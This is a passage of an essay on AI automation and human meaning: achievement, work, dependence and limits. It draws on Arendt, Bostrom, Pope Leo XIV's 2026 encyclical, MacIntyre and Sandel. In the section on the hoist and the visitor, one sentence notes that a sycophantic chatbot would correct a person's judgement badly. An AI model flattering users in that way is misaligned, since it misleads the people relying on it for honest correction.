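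Automating what Arendt calls labour has seldom deprived anyone of an achievement, and few people miss washing sheets by hand. Automating what she calls work can deprive people of one, because a carpenter can point to a table and say "I made this". A published theorem is like the table in that it lasts and others build on it. What Arendt calls action is the hardest to hand over, because if a machine apologised to my brother for me, I would not have apologised.

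Arendt did not think freedom from labour alone would make people happy. She feared "a society of laborers without labor", in which people had forgotten the higher activities that would make their free time worth having. She also worried that scientists would come to know things they could prove in formulas but no longer express in ordinary speech or thought. A 17-million-line proof with no written version comes very close to what she had in mind.

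Her low opinion of labour is harder to accept. Feeding a baby or bathing a frail parent produces nothing durable, yet many people would count it among the most important things they have done. This suggests that lasting results are only one source of meaning in what people do.

### Whether a hobby would do

One reply to Danaher and Nyholm is that people can find achievement outside paid work. An amateur, for example, can spend ten years learning a Chopin ballade without caring that thousands play it better. Danaher largely agrees. In *Automation and Utopia* (2019) he welcomes the end of most jobs and thinks people could flourish in games and other freely chosen pursuits, as Suits imagined.

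A mathematician could still prove theorems without looking up the machine's proofs. The work would still be difficult, but she would lose the chance to be first, as Lee Sedol did with new openings in Go. Without a job, she would also lose her salary, colleagues who know the subject and students who want to learn it. She would no longer have eight hours a day for mathematics, and few people could reach the frontier of number theory by working only on weekends.

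Another reply is that much paid work never offered achievement, so automation can't take it away. A person who checks invoices all day does produce little that Danaher and Nyholm would count as achievement, but the job may still mean something to that person. *Socially Useless Jobs* (2019), by the economists Robert Dur and Max van Lent, analysed surveys of about 100,000 workers in 47 countries. About 8 per cent thought their job was socially useless, and another 17 per cent were unsure. The other three quarters thought their work was useful to others, and far fewer people than that can have jobs full of difficult accomplishments.

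In *The Goods of Work (Other Than Money!)* (2016), the philosophers Anca Gheaus and Lisa Herzog list excellence as one good that people get from work, alongside contributing to society, belonging to a community and gaining recognition. A hospital cleaner may never do prize-winning work, but she contributes by protecting patients from infection. Losing the chance to contribute may be worse than losing the chance to excel. Aaronson can still prove theorems, perhaps brilliantly, but he no longer expects anyone to need him to.

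### Pride among people who use AI at work

There is little evidence on how people feel after handing much of their work to AI, and one famous result is unusable. A 2024 paper by a doctoral student at MIT reported that 82 per cent of scientists at a materials laboratory were less satisfied after AI took over much of the work of thinking up new materials. In May 2025 MIT said it had no confidence in the data.

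Software engineers are the large group whose work is most like that of mathematicians, because they also solve hard puzzles whose solutions a computer can test. Anthropic surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 for *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (2025). On average, they estimated that they used Claude in about 60 per cent of their work and were about 50 per cent more productive. Many enjoyed taking on tasks outside their speciality. Some missed writing code themselves, asked colleagues for help less often, or worried about losing the skills to check Claude's code. Shen and Tamkin's findings on programmers who learn with AI suggest that this worry is reasonable.

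This is a company reporting on staff who build its product, and people who dislike working with AI are unlikely to apply for jobs there. The productivity figures are also only the staff's own estimates. For these reasons, their regrets deserve more attention than their enthusiasm. The engineers seem to have divided partly by what they had liked about the job. Those who cared about having a working program gained from Claude, while those who loved the puzzle had less of it to solve. *Math after AI* makes much the same distinction between mathematicians who want an answer and those who want the challenge of finding it.

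Independent experiments suggest that using AI for one task can make later unaided work less engaging. In *Human-generative AI collaboration enhances task performance but undermines human's intrinsic motivation* (2025), Wu and colleagues had more than 3,500 people do short office tasks such as writing an email or a performance review. Those who used AI for the first task generally did it better. When they then did a different task alone, they reported more boredom and less interest than people who had worked alone throughout. Writing emails for a researcher is very different from pursuing a career, and the effect may have worn off by the evening. But a worker who switches between AI-assisted and unaided tasks all day could feel it repeatedly.

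None of this shows how people feel when AI can do the work entirely without them. In 2025 most engineers still had to direct the AI and correct its mistakes, which gave them a reason to be there.

### When nothing needs doing

Nick Bostrom considers that case in *Deep Utopia* (2024), where he imagines a "solved world" in which technology can do everything people need done. At first people lose only their jobs. If technology goes further, leisure loses much of its point as well. Nobody needs to exercise if a pill keeps them fit, or to study if a machine can put the knowledge into their brain. A robot might even look after a child better than the child's parents could.

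Bostrom thinks life in such a world could still be very good. People could feel great pleasure, enjoy beauty and absorb themselves in activities they valued for their own sake. They could also give themselves artificial purposes by taking up games and other challenges that forbid using the machine. Some real purposes would remain, because people sometimes care who does a thing as well as whether it gets done. For example, someone who promised to sing at a friend's wedding would still have to sing, even if another singer would be better.

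These remaining purposes are the most promising answer to Aaronson's loss, because they make a particular person needed again. A mother in a care home wants her daughter to visit, and no machine could take the daughter's place. The 2026 papal encyclical defends the dignity of work on grounds that also go beyond output. But these purposes depend on what other people happen to want. A doctoral student may want to learn from a human supervisor who has struggled with the same proof, or she may prefer an AI tutor that is available at three in the morning.

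People could agree to rely on one another even when they don't have to, as when a grandmother asks a child to help with a cake she could bake faster alone. The child is delighted as long as he thinks he is helping. An adult who found out that his department had kept him on just so he would feel useful would probably feel differently, even if his colleagues meant it kindly.

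## The papal encyclical of 2026 on human limits

In Bostrom's solved world, machines have removed most of people's reasons to need one another, and he has to look for purposes that would survive. *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), the first encyclical of Pope Leo XIV, gives the fullest recent defence of the opposite view, that needing others is part of a good life. Leo argues that illness, old age and other limits are more than defects, because people often grow through them. Readers can judge much of his argument without sharing his religion.

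### A letter for another industrial revolution

An encyclical is a formal letter in which a pope sets out Church teaching. Pope Leo XIV signed this one on 15 May 2026 and released it on 25 May. The signing came exactly 135 years after Leo XIII's *Rerum Novarum*, which dealt with workers and employers in the age of factories. The Pillar's *Magnifica humanitas* reports that Leo XIV chose his papal name with that letter in mind because he saw AI as part of another industrial revolution. The new encyclical is about 42,000 words long, according to Harvard Divinity School's *HDS Professors Clooney, Zegarra Reflect on Pope Leo's AI Encyclical* (2026).

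Its forerunner was *Antiqua et Nova*, a note on AI and human intelligence that two Vatican departments issued in January 2025 under Pope Francis. The note objected to defining intelligence by the tasks a system can perform. It held that human intelligence belongs to a whole person, who has a body and lives among other people. It described AI as a product of this intelligence, not another form of it, and warned that AI can deskill workers. Leo takes up the same themes but gives much more attention to human weakness.

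In the encyclical, the pope defends human dignity without playing down what machines can do. In paragraph 99 he grants that AI often surpasses people in speed and computation, but denies that it has experience, understanding or a conscience. In paragraph 100 he warns against relying on it too much.

The denial of understanding is the most disputable of the three. If understanding is the set of abilities Hills describes, such as explaining a conclusion and applying the reasons to a new case, current systems show a good deal of it. If it also requires experience, the denial depends on the claim about experience, and nobody has a reliable test for experience in a machine. The Immanent Frame reports that the American political writer Yuval Levin finds the encyclical's account of AI too narrow and dismissive. It adds its own complaint that AI could take over much of what people now decide and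 do for themselves, even if no one's dreams of transcending human nature come true, and AI would not need a conscience to do this.

Leo's claim about human worth doesn't depend on what machines lack. In paragraphs 112 and 113, he rejects efficiency as the measure of a person. If he is right, a shopkeeper's worth is the same whether or not the calculator beside her is conscious. He can still allow people to judge a calculation by its speed and accuracy.

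Paragraphs 118 to 122 contain the main argument about limits. Leo complains that people tend to see incapacity, illness, old age and suffering mainly as defects to correct, and argues that "humanity flourishes not despite limitations, but often through them".

Paragraph 128 contrasts an error in an algorithm with an error in a life. A programmer who finds a bug removes it, and the program is no better for having had it. A man who neglected his children can't delete those years, but remorse may make him a more patient grandfather. The contrast is less sharp for modern AI, because developers train a model by correcting its errors. It also leaves out the children, who suffered the neglect their father learned from. He can still apologise to them, and they can forgive him, a kind of repair that debugging doesn't provide.

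Chapter four is about work. According to the National Catholic Reporter, Leo counts dignified work as part of a flourishing life, along with health, virtue, leisure and friendship with God and neighbour. A woman who loses her job to a machine therefore loses more than her wages, even if the machine does the job better. John Paul II had argued in *Laborem Exercens* (1981) that work gets its dignity primarily from the person doing it, whatever the job. That principle helps defend the work of hospital cleaners, which the argument about achievement gaps largely overlooks, but it doesn't settle how many cleaners a hospital should employ once a robot is cheaper.

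The same chapter treats dependence as a threat to freedom and discusses it alongside commercialisation and social control. Leo thus approves of needing other people but is wary of depending on digital products. He needs to explain how the two differ, since both involve being unable to manage alone.

### Which steps need faith

The argument has roughly six steps:

1. Every human life has limits, including illness, ageing and the need for help.
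2. Some goods, such as patience, trust and forgiveness, exist only among people who have limits.
3. Some limits are therefore more than defects.
4. A person's worth doesn't depend on how efficiently she performs.
5. A machine that outperforms her therefore doesn't lower her worth.
6. Only God's grace allows people truly to go beyond their nature.

Only the sixth step clearly needs faith. National Catholic Register's *Magnifica Humanitas* similarly argues, from within the Church, that people can see why finitude is essential to their humanity without being Christian. Someone who rejects the sixth step can keep the other five, but loses Leo's assurance that there is something better than technology for people who long to escape their limits.

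The fourth step is less clear. Leo bases it on the belief that God made every person in his own image. A secular reader could follow Kant, who thought that people have a dignity beyond any price, or could hold that people matter because their lives can go well or badly for them. On either view, a newborn baby matters fully even though it can do almost nothing. Harcourt, in *Three cheers for Magnifica Humanitas*, welcomes the encyclical but argues that human uniqueness needs no theological foundation. He begins with a robot half marathon in Beijing, where the crowd cheered a winner that crossed the line with no sweat, pride or exhaustion. Believers and unbelievers can both see that the robot lacked pride. But being unique is different from having worth, because people would not matter less if another creature turned out to matter too.

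Traditionalist Catholics have also attacked the same step. LifeSiteNews (2026) objects that Leo reaffirms the doctrine of infinite human dignity, which it considers a departure from the Church's theological tradition. That tradition usually reserves the word "infinite" for God. The dispute matters to theologians, but the argument about machines requires only that people's worth not depend on their performance, which could be true even if that worth were finite.

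The move from the second step to the third is valid but proves less than it may seem to. Nobody can forgive where nobody has done wrong, or be brave where nothing is at stake. That is a reason not to want a life with no limits at all, but hardly a reason to keep any particular limit. When doctors wiped out smallpox, people lost one occasion for courage and devoted nursing, but many others remained. Leo is also right to say "often", because illness makes some people kinder and others bitter.

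### MacIntyre on needing other people

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre gives the second step more substance in *Dependent Rational Animals* (1999). Everyone begins life helpless, and most people become ill, frail or disabled at some time. Yet moral philosophers, he complains, usually write as if their readers were healthy adults, and mention ill and disabled people only as others whom "we" might help. MacIntyre thinks of disability as a scale on which everyone moves up and down.

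He also argues that people learn to think for themselves only by depending on others. A small child acts on what she wants now. She has to learn to stand back from a desire, ask whether acting on it would be good, and imagine several futures she might choose between. She learns this from adults who look after her before they know how she will turn out, and whether or not she is clever or charming. Even as an adult she needs friends and colleagues to correct her. A friend may know something she has missed, or may notice that she is being unfair to someone because she dislikes him.

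If this is right, people need virtues for receiving help as well as for giving it. Aristotle admired a "great-souled" man who enjoys helping others, is ashamed to be helped and prefers to forget the help he has received. MacIntyre thinks this man has an illusion of self-sufficiency, and places what he calls the virtues of acknowledged dependence, such as gratitude, alongside the virtues of independence. A daughter who cares for her frail mother is returning some of the care she received as a child, but what two people give each other is seldom equal. People often receive care from their parents and give it to their children, or to a stranger who can never return it.

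MacIntyre was a Catholic and drew on Thomas Aquinas, but this part of his argument relies on ordinary facts about childhood and illness. Gehlen also started from the helplessness of infants and concluded that people need firm institutions, while MacIntyre put more weight on families and neighbours who look after one another. His argument shows that the virtues require dependence, which is a weaker claim than that more dependence makes people better. For example, a woman who learned patience while recovering from an operation doesn't need another operation to stay patient.

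### Sandel on gifts

T., the visitor in Anders's diary, was ashamed of having been born rather than made. The American philosopher Michael Sandel thinks we should value being born with qualities nobody chose. In *The Case Against Perfection* (2004), he argues against using genetic engineering to give people better muscles, memories or moods than health requires. He observes that people choose their friends and spouses partly for their attractive qualities but don't choose their children, so being a parent teaches what the theologian William F. May calls an "openness to the unbidden".

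As Bierma reports in *The Case For and Against Perfection*, Sandel expects the drive to master human nature to erode humility, because people would come to see their talents as their own creation. It would also burden parents with too much responsibility by making them answer for traits that used to be a matter of chance. Finally, it would weaken solidarity, because successful people who think they owe their abilities to nobody have less reason to share the rewards with less lucky people.

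The last point applies to AI even without genetic engineering. A translator might live off her gift for languages for twenty years, then see her income halve because of a program she had no part in making. She isn't responsible for her gift or for its fall in value. People who recognise that the same is true of their own talents have a reason to support her and to be less proud of the abilities machines can't yet match.

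Sandel wants the idea of a gift to make sense to people without religion, and it partly does. Anyone can see that she didn't earn her genes, and can be glad of them. But a gift from God has a giver, whom she can thank and would perhaps wrong by throwing the gift away. Good luck has no giver, so a person who finds money in the street may feel fortunate and still change it into another currency. The secular version therefore supports humility and sharing much better than it supports leaving human nature as it is.

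Critics of Sandel also point out that parents already try to shape their children with tutors and music lessons. He accepts the comparison and concludes that the pushiest of these parents are making the same mistake. Parents can now go further, because companies such as Orchid and Nucleus Genomics offer to score embryos for traits influenced by many genes. A couple who want to spare a child a painful disease and a couple who want a taller one may order the same test. Sandel would judge them differently, because he allows medicine that restores health. That distinction is clear in these cases but much harder to apply to, say, a slightly raised risk of depression.

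### The case for overcoming limits

Transhumanists hold that people should use technology to overcome human limits, including ageing and limited intelligence, where they safely can. Bostrom made their case against writers like Leo in a story, *The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant* (2005). A dragon, which stands for ageing and death, demands thousands of human lives every day. Since nobody can defeat it, people organise the deliveries efficiently, and wise men explain that being eaten gives life its shape and meaning. When engineers design a weapon that could kill the dragon, some of these wise men object. Bostrom suspects that people praise limits because they have long been unable to remove them, and that the praise becomes an excuse for not trying.

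Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, turn this suspicion into a method. They define status quo bias as an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the current state of affairs. In one of their examples, researchers asked California electricity customers to choose among six combinations of price and reliability. Among customers with very reliable service, 60.2 per cent preferred their current combination, and only 5.7 per cent wanted the cheaper, less reliable service that another group had. In that other group, 58.3 per cent preferred their current combination. Some customers may have adapted to their service, so the example doesn't prove bias by itself. Bostrom and Ord accept that single findings have other explanations and base their case on many studies together.

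Their test applies to anything that varies by degree, such as intelligence. Suppose someone says that raising everyone's intelligence would be bad, even by a safe method. The test is to ask her whether lowering it would be good. If she says no, she thinks that human intelligence is already at or near the best level. That would be a remarkable coincidence, since few of the many possible levels are that good, so she needs to give a reason for thinking it.

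According to the extract in LessWrong's *Reversal test*, Bostrom and Ord think people can often justify opposing a change in either direction. Almost nobody wants a body temperature two degrees higher or lower, because the body's chemistry is tuned to the present one. Changes in both directions can also be unattractive because they are costly or risky. The argument from tuning is weaker for intelligence. Evolution favoured whatever left more descendants in past conditions, and it had to balance the benefits of a larger brain against the extra food it needed and the danger it added to births. Food is now plentiful in many countries and surgeons can deliver babies safely, so the old compromise need not be the best one today.

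Bostrom and Ord add a second test for people who still prefer the present level of intelligence. In their scenario, a chemical in the water supply is about to lower everyone's intelligence, and a safe genetic treatment would exactly offset the loss. Most people would accept the treatment. Years later the chemical is about to disappear, and since the treatment is permanent, everyone will become more intelligent than before. Anyone who finds it absurd for the government to add more of the chemical to prevent this seems to accept that higher intelligence would be good. They could still argue that people had no right to bring it about, but not that the result would be worse.

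### Objecting to an outlook

Leo replies to transhumanists that he supports efforts to relieve suffering but rejects an outlook that treats every weakness as a fault and every person as something to optimise. Sandel similarly says that his deepest objection is to the attitude behind enhancement more than to its aim.

The reply works as far as attitudes go. Bostrom and Ord assess only consequences, and they leave open whether moral rules forbid some ways of bringing about good ones. A pope who condemns contempt for the weak can still believe that it would be good for people to have more memory, so he isn't claiming that they already have exactly the right amount.

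But the claim that people flourish through limitations is partly about consequences, and the test does apply to that part. Even if forgetfulness teaches humility, few would say that people would be better off forgetting twice as much. A defender of limits would then have to explain why the present amount of forgetting teaches the right amount of humility, and can't do that just by saying that limits often do people good.

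The claim about needing other people is easier to defend because it doesn't imply that the current amount of need is best. Being needed more would help many lonely people, while an exhausted daughter might benefit from being needed less. Someone can accept both points and still believe that life would be poor if nobody needed anyone.

An objection to an outlook also gives little guidance about particular treatments. Suppose a safe drug slows memory loss in old age and also improves the memory of healthy thirty-year-olds. Giving it to the old relieves suffering. Among the younger users are a nurse who wants to make fewer mistakes with doses and a man who can't bear to be second-best at anything. Leo's criticism applies to the man but hardly to the nurse, though both take the same drug. So the reply shows that his objection isn't mere status quo bias, but it gives neither of them a reason to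 refuse the drug.

Christians disagree about how far to go. *On the Magnificence of Humanity*, a response by Christian transhumanists, praises the encyclical's pastoral approach and adopts its question about what new technologies will do for those who have least. It makes sense to ask this about the drug, because a treatment that only rich people can buy may widen the gap between them and everyone else. Engels, in *Magnifica Humanitas*, calls the encyclical brave and necessary but writes in his subtitle that it "almost said no".

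### A hoist and a visitor

The last question is whether dependence on people and dependence on machines differ in kind. Suppose the mother who kept falling has moved into a care home, where a mechanical hoist lifts her out of bed and her daughter visits on Sundays. She depends on both. If the hoist breaks she stays in bed, and if her daughter stops coming she is alone, and she can't fix either problem herself.

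One difference is that the daughter, unlike the hoist, can care about her. Leo's paragraph 99 implies that a talking robot couldn't care about her either, however warmly it spoke. But most dependence on people involves no such care. The mother also depends on power station workers who have never heard of her. Caring matters where it is part of what she wants. She wants the hoist only to lift her, but she wants her daughter to come out of fondness, so a machine that produced the same conversation would not give her the same thing.

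Another difference, suggested by MacIntyre's account, is that people who help one another belong to a network in which the helper will one day need help. The mother can still give her daughter advice, or at least thanks, but a hoist has no use for either. In return for a chatbot's help, she gives a subscription fee or her data to a company, not to someone who has sat with her. Friends can also correct her judgement because they know her and will tell her things she doesn't want to hear. A chatbot could do some of this, though a sycophantic one would do it badly.

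These differences don't always favour human help. Many disabled people would rather use an electric wheelchair than wait for somebody to push them, and a blind man with a program that reads his letters aloud no longer has to show his bank statements to a neighbour. Human carers can be late, resentful or cruel, and someone who depends on them may have to be pleasant all day to get what she needs. A machine can spare her this. It is easier to praise dependence on other people when you don't need their help with basic tasks such as using the toilet.

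Someone who depends on a machine also depends on people. With the hoist, these are the people who make and service it, and the care home that decides how many to buy. A chatbot company can also raise the price or use what it learns to sell things, which is probably why Leo discusses dependence together with commercialisation and control. If the mother came to rely on a chatbot, the company might have millions of other users and no particular reason to listen to her. Her daughter could exploit her too, but would still have to face her on Sunday.

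The difference in kind therefore lies in the relationship, and it matters most for help whose value comes from who gives it. For lifting, reading letters and adding up bills, it matters more whether the help is reliable, who controls it and what happens when it stops. A care home that buys hoists so that its staff have time to sit and talk with residents uses machines in a way Leo could welcome. If it buys them to halve its staff, the mother will get out of bed just as safely but may have nobody to talk to until Sunday.
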